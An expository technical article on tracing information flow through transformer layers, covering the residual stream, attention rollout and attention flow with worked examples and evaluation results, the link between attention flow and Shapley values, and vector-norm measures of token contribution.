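# Methods for tracing information flow and compression through transformer layers

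## What moves between layers, and what compression can mean

A transformer is a neural network that represents each item in a sequence as a vector (a list of numbers) and revises all the vectors in a series of steps called layers. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After the last layer, they convert the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

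The numbers in these vectors come from training rather than hand design. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, have therefore built methods to trace how information from one token reaches another token's vector and to measure how much the vectors are compressed along the way. These methods all rely on the same few parts of the architecture.

### The parts of a transformer

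The model starts by looking up a learned vector for each token, the token's embedding. Its length, the width of the model, is 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B. Each layer then computes updates and adds them to the vector already present at each position. The vector that results after a given layer is the token representation at that layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a sum:

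$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the updates from the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer $k$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head multiplies the representation by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. The score of position $j$ for position $i$ is the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The head then takes the sum of the value vectors, weighted by attention, and multiplies it by an output matrix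 that brings it back to the width of the residual stream.

These steps are linear once the weights are fixed, so the output of a head splits into one vector per source position. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use this form:

$$\mathrm{Attn}^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\, x_j W^h_V W^h_O$$

The weight $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is only one factor in what position $j$ contributes. A position with a weight of 0.9 contributes almost nothing if its transformed vector is nearly zero. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that when a sequence has more tokens than the head has dimensions (64 in BERT, an early Google language model), there are in general infinitely many sets of attention weights that produce exactly the same output.

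Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets the weight to zero whenever $j$ comes after $i$. The vector at position $t$ therefore depends only on tokens 1 to $t$. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses this property to reconstruct prompts. BERT has no causal mask, so the vector at each position can depend on tokens both before and after it.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix that usually makes it several times wider, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores the original width.

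Layer normalization rescales a vector to a standard size. In most recent models, this happens just before the vector enters a block. Because the scaling factor depends on the whole vector, normalization makes it harder to split the vector into contributions. Barez and colleagues leave normalization out of their notation, reasoning that for one fixed input it is close to a linear map with a constant scale. Ferrando and Voita linearize it in a similar way. Additive accounts of this kind hold for the input analyzed but may not hold for a different one.

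### How one position comes to hold other tokens

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) uses the example "the key to the cabinets". A model continuing this sentence must choose a singular verb to agree with "key", although "cabinets" is nearer and plural. A causal model predicts the verb from the vector at "cabinets", the last position.

Suppose that a head in layer 1 gives "to" an attention weight of 0.7 on "key" (the numbers here are invented). After that layer, the vector at "to" is its own embedding plus 0.7 times a transformed copy of the vector for "key", plus smaller terms. Suppose also that a head in layer 2 gives "cabinets" a weight of 0.8 on "to" and none on "key". This head copies a transformed version of the whole vector at "to", including the part that came from "key". The layer 2 attention map shows a link from "cabinets" to "to", and a reader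 who took it at face value would conclude that a preposition decided the verb.

The mixing is heavy in practice. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model without a mask on this verb task and found almost uniform attention weights above the third layer, which they attributed to the vectors all carrying similar information by then. Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing in BERT by computing how strongly each representation responds to a small change in each input embedding, then dividing by the total over all inputs to get shares. Over 408 text samples, the median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own at 30% of positions. These shares measure sensitivity to small changes, and other measures of contribution could give different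 values. A causal mask also limits mixing, since the first position in a causal model receives nothing from other positions.

### The layer graph

Ferrando and Voita draw the network as a graph with positions along one axis and layers along the other. Each position has two nodes per layer, one for its representation after the attention block and one for its representation after the whole layer. Four types of edge connect the nodes.

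| Edge | Runs from | Runs to | Vector it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, one per head and source | position $j$ after layer $\ell-1$ | position $i$ after the attention block of layer $\ell$ | $j$'s value vector times the output matrix, scaled by the attention weight |
| Residual, past attention | position $i$ after layer $\ell-1$ | position $i$ after the attention block of layer $\ell$ | the old vector, unchanged |
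| Feed-forward | position $i$ after the attention block | position $i$ after layer $\ell$ | the feed-forward output |
| Residual, past feed-forward | position $i$ after the attention block | position $i$ after layer $\ell$ | the old vector, unchanged |

Even a short text produces a graph with many edges. Five tokens under a causal mask form 15 pairs of source and destination, counting each position with itself. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so each layer has 180 attention edges and 15 others, for a total of 2,340. A route from "key" at the input to "cabinets" at the top can move to a later position at any layer. There are 364 such routes if we distinguish them only by their position after each layer.

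Tracing methods assign numbers to the edges and combine them along routes. Attention rollout, for instance, multiplies the attention weights along each route and adds up the products from all routes. Attention flow treats the weights as edge capacities and computes the maximum flow.

Another common way to draw the network uses the heads and feed-forward blocks as nodes. Every block adds its output to the same running sum, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, so a head in layer 2 can feed a block in layer 9 directly, and the graph has an edge between them. In the graph of positions, this link appears as a chain of residual edges. Researchers tend to use positions to study which tokens matter, and heads and blocks to study which components matter.

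### What "information flow" refers to

"Information flow" means quite different things in different papers. In *METER* (2026), a study of causal reasoning in language models, it means a saliency score between two tokens at one layer. *InfoFlow* (2026) replaces each vector with the set of input positions whose information it can contain, and tracks how that set grows from layer to layer. In work on circuits, which are small subgraphs responsible for one behaviour, the term means an edge between components.

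These usages reflect three questions. The first is about influence, meaning whether, and by how much, the vector at "cabinets" would change if the token "key" were a different word. The second is about readability, meaning whether someone who has only the vector at "cabinets" can work out that the subject is singular. The third is about dependence, which a researcher tests by altering or removing part of the vector and checking whether the model still picks the right verb.

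The evidence suggests that answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A token can contribute little to the vector at its position and still be identified from it. In BERT's last layer, a token's median share of influence on its own vector is down to 10.7%, yet Brunner and colleagues could still identify 93% of the tokens by applying a learned linear map and then searching for the nearest input embedding. They searched only among tokens of the same text, a few dozen candidates, which is far easier than searching the whole vocabulary.

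Information about a later token can be read from a vector that the token did not influence. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used single vectors from the model GPT-J-6B to try to predict what it would output at later positions. At some layers, their predictions matched the model's outputs with more than 48% accuracy. The causal mask prevents later tokens from influencing those vectors, so the vectors hold information from earlier tokens that makes the continuation predictable.

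A model does not necessarily use the information that can be read from its vectors, which matters most when interpreting the model. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small models to close nested brackets correctly. On harder versions of the task, a probe (a simple predictor fitted to the residual stream vectors) estimated nesting depth with a correlation of 0.67 to the true depth. Removing the directions that the probe relied on did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking the one attention edge from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random edge. However, further interventions on queries and keys indicated that the depth directions help set the attention weights, so it would be too strong to call depth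 unused. The evidence is also limited to models with two layers of one head each, and to a task in which a single earlier token determines the answer.

Information that probes can't easily decode can also affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in transformers that count objects in images, probes recovered little about the count from middle-layer vectors, yet swapping those vectors between runs flipped the model's answer.

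### Three senses of compression

"Compression" is also used loosely. It can mean that most of the variance in a set of vectors lies along a few directions. It can mean that the vectors have fewer degrees of freedom, so a few numbers are enough to specify each one. Or it can mean a loss of recoverable information, where different inputs produce indistinguishable vectors.

Variance can become concentrated in one direction without any loss of information. Suppose a cloud of points in the plane has a variance of 1 in each of two independent coordinates. Multiplying the first coordinate by 100 raises its variance to 10,000, so one direction now holds 99.99% of the total. This is extreme compression by the variance standard, but each point still needs two numbers to specify it, and dividing the first coordinate by 100 recovers every original point exactly.

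Points spread evenly around a circle have the same variance in every direction, although a single number, the angle, specifies each point. Doubling every angle moves opposite points to the same position, and no procedure can then separate them. This loses information, but the points still cover the circle evenly, with the same variance and a single degree of freedom.

*Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) gives an exact rule for linear maps in an appendix. If a matrix is applied to $n$ continuous numbers, they can be recovered exactly if its rank is $n$, while a lower rank loses information irreversibly. If the inputs come from a finite set, the matrix only needs to map each member to a different point. This weaker condition applies to text because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so even a projection onto a single line could, in principle, keep all of them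 distinct.

Actual models seem to keep prompts distinct. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a causal transformer with smooth components, random initialization and ordinary gradient training, any two different prompts have different last-token vectors with probability one. They also made billions of comparisons across six language models and found no collisions. Concentrated variance in a layer is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the layer has lost information.

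The theorem applies to exact real numbers, however, and computers use rounded ones. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Even when vectors are distinct, decoding them may not be feasible. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) argues that a model should count as invertible only if it is computationally feasible to find a mapping back to the inputs. A claim that a layer loses information therefore needs to specify the precision and the decoder.

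### Within-prompt and across-prompt matrices

To measure compression in any sense, a researcher must first choose which vectors to collect. A within-prompt matrix holds the representations of all tokens of one prompt at one layer, with one token per row. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses within-prompt matrices. An across-prompt matrix holds the representations of one position, usually the last, over many prompts at one layer, with one prompt per row. The collision tests of Nikolaou and colleagues and of von Strauss compare vectors collected across prompts in this way.

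The variation in a within-prompt matrix is between positions in a single text, while in an across-prompt matrix it is between texts. Under a causal mask, the rows of a within-prompt matrix draw on overlapping context, since each depends on all the tokens before it. The number of rows also limits how many directions a matrix can span. A five-token prompt can span at most five directions, however wide the model is, while ten thousand prompts can span the full width. A low count of directions from short prompts may therefore reflect only their length.

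Special tokens make the choice of matrix matter more. Many models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every text. In a causal model, this token can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same in every prompt, and an across-prompt matrix for that position would have identical rows.

The BOS token is also the usual attention sink, a token that receives much attention although it carries little content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that both properties are essential to the definition. It cites a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token frequently draws the most attention in 98% of heads. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) notes that some architectures have little or no sink.

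A massive activation is an extremely large value in a few coordinates of one token's representation. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, counted an activation as massive if its magnitude was above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they measured a peak of 2,622 against a median of 0.2. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, described massive activations as pervasive.

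Massive activations typically occur at the BOS token, which can make its row so much longer than the others that it dominates a within-prompt matrix. An across-prompt matrix of last positions usually avoids this problem. But in LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues also found massive activations at the first full stop or line break of a text, so an across-prompt matrix would still contain them if each prompt were a single sentence ending in a full stop.

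## Attention rollout and attention flow

Attention rollout and attention flow both combine the attention weights of all layers into one score per input token. Abnar and Zuidema introduced them because, from layer 2 on, attention weights refer to vectors that already mix information from multiple input tokens. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT, a position's own token typically remains the largest single contributor to its vector. An upper-layer attention map therefore still indicates which input tokens are attended to, but only approximately.

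In a blog post on the two methods, Abnar traces attention for the phrase "the key to the cabinets" through the six-layer verb model described earlier, which uses an extra classification token to make its prediction. In layer 1, the position of the missing verb attends mostly to "key". In layer 3, the classification token attends mostly to the verb's position. The last layer's attention map is nearly uniform and doesn't show this route from "key" to the classification token.

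### Raw attention as evidence

Combining attention weights across layers is of little use if the weights don't explain a model's predictions, and in 2019 researchers disagreed about whether they do. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, summarize the two conditions for a faithful explanation that Jain and Wallace set in *Attention is not Explanation*. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and they should be exclusive, meaning that very different weights should not lead to the same prediction. Jain and Wallace found that attention met neither condition across several language tasks. To test exclusivity, they searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but left the prediction almost unchanged.

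Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, they treat attention as one plausible explanation, not necessarily the only one, and propose checking whether an attention pattern is plausible under the model. This check matters for the adversarial weights because someone who sets weights by hand can choose a pattern that the trained model would never produce, and such a pattern is weak evidence about the weights it did produce.

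The reply weakens the argument from exclusivity more than the argument from disagreement with other measures. Gradients are also flawed, so disagreement with them is not conclusive either. A more direct test uses sentences in which the right answer depends on a known word. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) masked the verb in sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne" and tested whether attention from the masked position favoured the word that determines the verb's form, here "pictures". BERT chose the right form 96% of the time, but its raw attention weights identified the decisive word less well than random scores did. Mixing may partly explain this, since in upper layers the information from "pictures" may have moved to another position.

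An attention weight is most defensibly treated as evidence of a possible route for information, which an intervention can then test. Attention rollout and attention flow correct for the mixing of information between layers, but they have all the other weaknesses of attention weights.

### From weights to scores

Let $V_\ell$ be the matrix of token representations after layer $\ell$, one token per row, and let $W$ be the layer's attention weights averaged over heads. Abnar and Zuidema approximate the next layer as

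$$V_{\ell+1} = V_\ell + W V_\ell = (W + I)\,V_\ell$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection, which carries each old vector forward. The formula leaves out the value and output matrices, layer normalization and the feed-forward block. Each row of $W + I$ adds up to 2, so they halve it:

$$A = 0.5W + 0.5I$$

Under this approximation, half of every new vector comes from the same position's old vector and half comes from attention.

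Rollout treats the entries of $A$ as proportions. If position 3 takes 35% of its vector from position 2, and position 2 took 40% of its own from token 1, then this route brings 14% of token 1 to position 3. The score of a token is the sum over all routes. Matrix multiplication computes this sum for every pair at once:

$$\tilde{A} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Row $i$ of $\tilde{A}$ holds the shares of the input tokens in position $i$ after layer $L$, and the shares add up to 1.

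Attention flow treats the same entries as edge capacities. The flow through an edge cannot exceed its capacity, and whatever enters an intermediate node must leave it. The score of token $j$ for position $i$ is the maximum flow between $i$ at the top and $j$ at the input. A single route can carry only the smallest capacity along it. When routes overlap, the sum of these minima can exceed the capacity of the edges they share, so the method needs a maximum-flow algorithm, which it runs separately for each input token.

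Abnar and Zuidema give the time complexity as $O(dn^2)$ for rollout and $O(d^2n^4)$ for flow, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. The rollout formula fits the case of tracing a single position down through the layers; ordinary multiplication of the full matrices takes on the order of $dn^3$ steps. For 12 layers and 1,000 tokens, the stated formulas give 12 million steps for rollout and 144 trillion for flow, ignoring constants. Flow is still practical for short texts. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) computed flows for GPT-2 as it continued "My name is John, my profession is", which took one to two seconds per step on a personal computer. For larger cases they suggest merging layers or grouping tokens, which makes the result coarser.

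### A worked example

Take three tokens, two layers and a causal mask. The attention weights of layer 1, and the matrix $A_1$ that follows from them, are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ .8 & .2 & 0 \\ .1 & .8 & .1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ .4 & .6 & 0 \\ .05 & .4 & .55 \end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 2, the third position has the weights $[.1, .7, .2]$, which become $[.05, .35, .60]$ after adding the residual connection and halving.

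Rollout multiplies this row by $A_1$:

- Token 1: $.05 \times 1 + .35 \times .4 + .60 \times .05 = .22$
- Token 2: $.35 \times .6 + .60 \times .4 = .45$
- Token 3: $.60 \times .55 = .33$

Flow replaces each product by the smaller of its two factors. With only two layers, no two routes to the same token share an edge, so the minima can simply be added:

- Token 1: $.05 + .35 + .05 = .45$
- Token 2: $.35 + .40 = .75$
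- Token 3: $.55$

| Score for the third position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, layer 2 | .10 | .70 | .20 | 1.00 |
| Rollout | .22 | .45 | .33 | 1.00 |
| Flow | .45 | .75 | .55 | 1.75 |
| Flow, divided by its sum | .26 | .43 | .31 | 1.00 |

Tracing increases token 1's weight the most, because position 2 already contained much of token 1's information before position 3 attended to position 2. Rollout assigns this route a value of .14, while flow assigns it .35, the smaller of its two edge weights.

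The flow scores add up to more than 1 because the method solves a separate problem for each token. The edge of .35 from position 3 to position 2 counts in full towards both token 1 and token 2, whereas rollout divides it between them. The gap also widens with depth. A route of ten edges at .5 each has a product of about .001 but a minimum of .5. Flow therefore spreads its scores over more tokens than rollout, which separates the tokens more sharply.

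### The 2020 experiments

Abnar and Zuidema tested the scores on their verb model, which has eight heads per layer and classifies 96% of sentences correctly. As a reference, they used blank-out, which replaces one input token at a time with an "unknown" token and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. For 2,000 test sentences, they computed the rank correlation between the blank-out scores and the attention-based scores of the classification token.

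| Correlation with blank-out | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | .69 | .10 | −.11 | −.09 | .20 | .29 |
| Rollout | .32 | .38 | .51 | .62 | .70 | .71 |
| Flow | .32 | .44 | .70 | .70 | .71 | .70 |

At layer 6, both methods correlate much more strongly with blank-out scores than raw attention does. The layer 6 correlations with input gradients are .46 for raw attention, .54 for rollout and .61 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema call flow more reliable than rollout because of this advantage and because its correlation rises earlier.

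Raw attention in layer 1 (the first column) already correlates at .69, almost as well as rollout through all six layers. Tracing therefore improves the correlation in the upper layers, but the result doesn't show that it finds much in this model that the first layer's raw attention lacks. In layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only in the residual term, which lowers the correlation from .69 to .32. Halving a row leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged, so the drop must come from the classification token's own entry, which the added .5 moves up the ranking.

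Results on individual sentences were mixed. Given "Mary convinced John of [blank] love", a pretrained BERT filled the gap with "her". Flow pointed to "Mary", while raw attention and rollout pointed to "John". Abnar suggests that multiplying weights exaggerates the differences between tokens and, with them, errors in the approximation.

The same comparison gave very different results on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Abnar and Zuidema used a copy trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews and compared the scores with input gradients on 100 samples. In the last layer, the correlations were .09 for raw attention, .13 for rollout and .14 for flow, and no method exceeded .14 at any layer they reported. The spread across samples was about .2, several times the differences between the methods.

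The comparison with gradients cannot fully explain the drop, because the verb model's correlations with gradients still reached .54 and .61. The task may be one reason, since a single noun decides the answer in the verb task, while sentiment can depend on many words. But the experiments also differ in the model and its training, so they cannot isolate a cause. The strong correlations come from one small model on one task, so researchers need to check rollout's accuracy again when they apply it to a different model.

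### Testing the simplifications

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* calls the equal split between residual connection and attention unjustified. In the worked example, changing the split changes which of the three tokens rollout ranks first. If attention supplied the whole of each new vector, rollout would give the tokens .68, .30 and .02. With the equal split, it gives .22, .45 and .33. With an attention share of one quarter, it gives .08, .30 and .62.

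In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) replaced rollout's fixed residual share of one half with a share estimated for each layer from the two branches during the forward pass. They compared rollout's average profile over positions with the directly measured influence of input tokens. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the mean distance between the two profiles was .62 for rollout without residual connections and .09 for the adaptive version, a reduction of roughly 85%. The reduction relative to the fixed half was about the same. For models with rotary position encoding, a common way to represent word order, the adaptive version also takes the value and output matrices into account, so the estimated residual share may not account for all of the improvement. The profiles are averages over many texts, so a close match does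 not guarantee good scores for a single prompt.

Averaging the heads can hide an important head. Metzger and colleagues gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "John is a good killer", which it rated negative with a probability of .89. Adding a smiling emoji changed the rating to positive, with a probability of .59, but the averaged flow still ranked "killer" as the most important ordinary token. They found heads whose entire flow went to the emoji only when they computed flow separately for each head. Abnar and Zuidema offer a compromise that keeps a single head separate at the layer of interest and averages the heads in all layers below it. Fully separate flows are harder to justify, because every head reads vectors that all the heads below have contributed to.

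Rollout and flow also ignore the length and direction of the value vectors, which the next section covers. They leave out the feed-forward blocks too, which hold most of a transformer layer's parameters and can amplify or cancel attention's output without changing that layer's attention weights.

A related limitation is that the calculation does not use the model's output, so the scores for the blank in the sentence about Mary and John are the same whether one wants to explain "her" or "his". Mondal and Jagtap report that in image models, rollout produces noisy maps that do not distinguish between classes. When used to explain the prediction of one of two animals in a picture, it may highlight both.

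Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a causal mask, and warned that both methods would favour early tokens in masked models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a strong form of this bias for attention without residual connections. If the query and key matrices and the accumulated value matrices stay bounded, the product of the attention matrices converges on the first token as layers are added, whatever the text. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there, and every layer adds to that share because softmax gives each permitted position a positive weight. In the worked example without residual connections, the share of position 3 attributed to token 1 rises from .10 after one layer to .68 after two.

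Residual connections slow this drift but don't necessarily stop it. Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that, under similar conditions, rollout still collapses onto the first token if the attention shares of successive layers sum to infinity, as they do when every layer's share is fixed at one half. Actual models have a limited number of layers, so what matters in practice is how far the drift has gone.

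Flow has a similar problem. To correct for position, Metzger and colleagues divided each flow by a factor that would give all tokens the same score in a network with equal capacities everywhere. In both GPT-2 and DialogPT, a dialogue model trained on Reddit conversations, the first token still contributed the most regardless of the text. They suggest that DialogPT's training data may have encouraged this, but since GPT-2 behaves the same way, the mask and the attention sink at the first position seem more likely causes.

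### Attention flow and Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. A player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds to the payoff on joining, averaged over all orders in which the players could join. The values add up to the total payoff, two players who always add the same amount as each other get equal values, and a player who never adds anything gets zero.

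Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, proved that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values of any game if one token receives more attention than another, and that rollout values cannot be either, for a similar reason. They argued that attention flows can be Shapley values. In their game, the players are representations in a single layer, and a group's payoff is the total flow through its members. Players in one layer have no edges between them, so, according to the proof, blocking one player removes its flow without changing the others'.

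Metzger and colleagues pointed out that this step is wrong because tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further along. Suppose a node draws on two tokens with a capacity of 0.5 each but can pass on only 0.5. Either token alone fills the outgoing edge, and the other then adds nothing.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) found in *Generalized Attention Flow* that a maximum flow is generally not unique, so a token's share in it is not well defined. In the worked example, the total flow from the third position to all three tokens together is 1.00, and valid ways of routing it give token 1 anything from .05 to .45. The Shapley values of the total-flow game are about .26, .38 and .36. The separately computed flows were .45, .75 and .55, which do not match the Shapley values even when scaled to add up to 1.

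Both teams repair the result by redefining the game's payoff. Metzger and colleagues define the payoff of a group as the sum of its members' separate maximum flows. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty that leaves only one optimal flow, then define the payoff as the sum of the members' shares in it. In each version, a player adds the same amount to any group it joins, so its Shapley value equals that amount by construction. Metzger and colleagues call the correspondence trivial.

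All of these games distribute attention flow, so their payoffs do not include the model's output or accuracy. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the total flow does not reflect whether the prediction is correct, but they also suggest that if a token's flow falls to zero at some layer, the model must already have extracted all of the token's information about the label. This does not follow, because the label is not part of the payoff.

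### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes rollout as one of two standard methods for transformers. Recent comparisons suggest that rollout is standard more because it is simple than because it is accurate, especially on text.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested raw attention, rollout and their version of attention flow on text classifiers without a causal mask. They masked the highest-scoring tokens, from 10% to 90% of each text, and recorded the average drop in the probability of the predicted class. A larger drop means the method found tokens that matter more. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a causal language model, by replacing token embeddings with zeros. Their score is the probability of the correct next token when only the top-ranked tokens remain, minus its probability when those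 tokens are removed, accumulated over different numbers of tokens.

| Test (higher is better) | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azarkhalili and Libbrecht: SST2, film reviews | .348 | .322 | .371 | – |
| IMDB, film reviews | .329 | .354 | .313 | – |
| Yelp, business reviews | .383 | .260 | .398 | – |
| Amazon, product reviews | .353 | .304 | .388 | – |
| AG News, news topics | .301 | .249 | .352 | – |
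| Jantsch and colleagues: Known 1000, facts | 19.57 | 2.46 | – | 8.56 |
| SQuAD, questions on a passage | 60.08 | 28.85 | – | 1.75 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 11.89 | 7.14 | – | 1.49 |

Rollout beats raw attention in only one of the eight rows. Flow beats raw attention by small margins on four of the five datasets with flow results. A variant that also uses gradients scores higher than plain flow on all five.

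In the Llama results, the raw scores come from the last layer alone, the map that rollout was meant to improve on. On factual prompts, rollout does worse than random scores. The drift towards early tokens is a plausible explanation, though Jantsch and colleagues did not test it. The drift cannot explain the results for the classifiers, because they have no causal mask.

Rollout has performed better on images, though not consistently. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) removed the highest-ranked parts of images from a small vision transformer's input and measured how much of the model's confidence remained, so lower scores are better. Rollout scored .211 and last-layer attention .367. The last-layer version also lacked the residual term, so the difference is not due to depth alone. On another dataset of product defects, rollout again improved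 on last-layer attention, but RISE, a method that perturbs the input, beat both.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found that rollout was highly stable under small changes to the image, but its maps were so flat that they located almost nothing. Stability alone doesn't show that a map is informative, since a method that always returned the same even map would also be perfectly stable. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) ranked rollout in the middle of eight methods for a vision-language model on the MMStar benchmark. In a test that restores the top-ranked evidence step by step, rollout scored .541 on correctly answered questions, about the same as information flow routes (.542) and below the best method (.603).

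Small differences like these may disappear under a different test. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods depends heavily on what replaces the removed parts of the input. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing embeddings can give a model inputs outside the range it was trained on. But they at least test rollout and last-layer attention with the same procedure, and the gap on factual prompts is 17 points.

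## Measuring the vectors that tokens contribute

Rollout and flow treat an attention weight as the amount that one position takes from another. Vector-based methods instead measure the vector that a head adds to the residual stream for each source token, which is the weight times a transformed copy of the token's representation. These vectors differ in length and direction from token to token.

### Splitting the output exactly

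Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, start from the fact that a head's output is a sum of one vector per source position. Over all heads $h$ and source positions $j$, the block's output at position $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, f^h(x_j), \qquad f^h(x) = (xW^h_V + b^h_V)\,W^h_O$$

For five source tokens and 12 heads, this sum has 60 vectors. The residual connection adds one more, the old representation $x_i$.

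In BERT, layer normalization comes after this sum. It subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned scales $\gamma$ and offsets $\beta$. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the subtraction splits across the terms. The standard deviation does not split, but on a given input it is a single known number, and each term can be divided by it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, write the result for a sum $y = \sum_j y_j$ as

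$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $m$ is the mean, $s$ the standard deviation, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.

For example, suppose $y = (3,1)$ is the sum of $(3,0)$ from one token and $(0,1)$ from another. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so the normalized vector is $(1,-1)$, ignoring $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The first token's part becomes $(1.5,-1.5)$ and the second's becomes $(-.5,.5)$, which add up to $(1,-1)$. The second token's part now points opposite to the normalized vector, although it pointed partly along $y$ before normalization.

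GPT-2 and Llama normalize a vector before it enters the block. For these models, Ferrando and Voita hold the standard deviation constant, write normalization as a matrix, and place that matrix in front of the value matrix inside $f^h$.

The parts add up exactly to the vector that the model computed, but only for the input analyzed. Replacing "key" with "keys" would change the token's value vector and also the attention weight that every later position gives it, so we cannot use the size of a part to predict how the output would change if the token were different.

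### Vector length as a measure of contribution

Kobayashi and colleagues measure a token's contribution by the length (Euclidean norm) of its weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of .9 and another a weight of .1. If the first token's transformed vector has a length of .1 and the second's has a length of 5, the contributions are .09 and .5, so the second token contributes more than five times as much with a ninth of the attention.

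They applied the measure to BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. Within a head, the transformed vectors were typically between .78 and 1.22 times their average length, so for most tokens, weights and lengths would not give very different results. Lengths varied much more in some heads, and in the most variable one they ranged from .96 to 12.66.

The two measures differ most on a few special tokens. BERT places a separator token, [SEP], after each passage. Earlier work had found that this token receives very large attention weights, but that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the token's vectors are short where its attention weights are large.

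| Token type | Rank correlation between attention weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −.69 |
| [CLS], the classification token | −.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −.25 |
| All other tokens | −.06 |

This supports an earlier hypothesis that a head attends to [SEP] when it has nothing useful to collect. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing, but it can put its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

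Similarly, words that were rarer in BERT's training data had longer transformed vectors (rank correlation .75), while frequency had almost no correlation with attention weights (.06). Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were .69 and .28. An attention map would largely fail to show that BERT takes in less from common words. Vector lengths also gave more accurate word alignments than attention weights did in a German-to-English translation model.

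In the 2021 paper, the same team extended the measure to the residual connection and normalization. They split each position's output into a part from its own old representation and a part from all other tokens. Their "mixing ratio" is the length of the second part divided by the sum of the two lengths, and it varies greatly depending on which components it includes.

| Measure | Mean mixing ratio, BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
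|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights with rollout's equal split | 48.6% | 47.9% |
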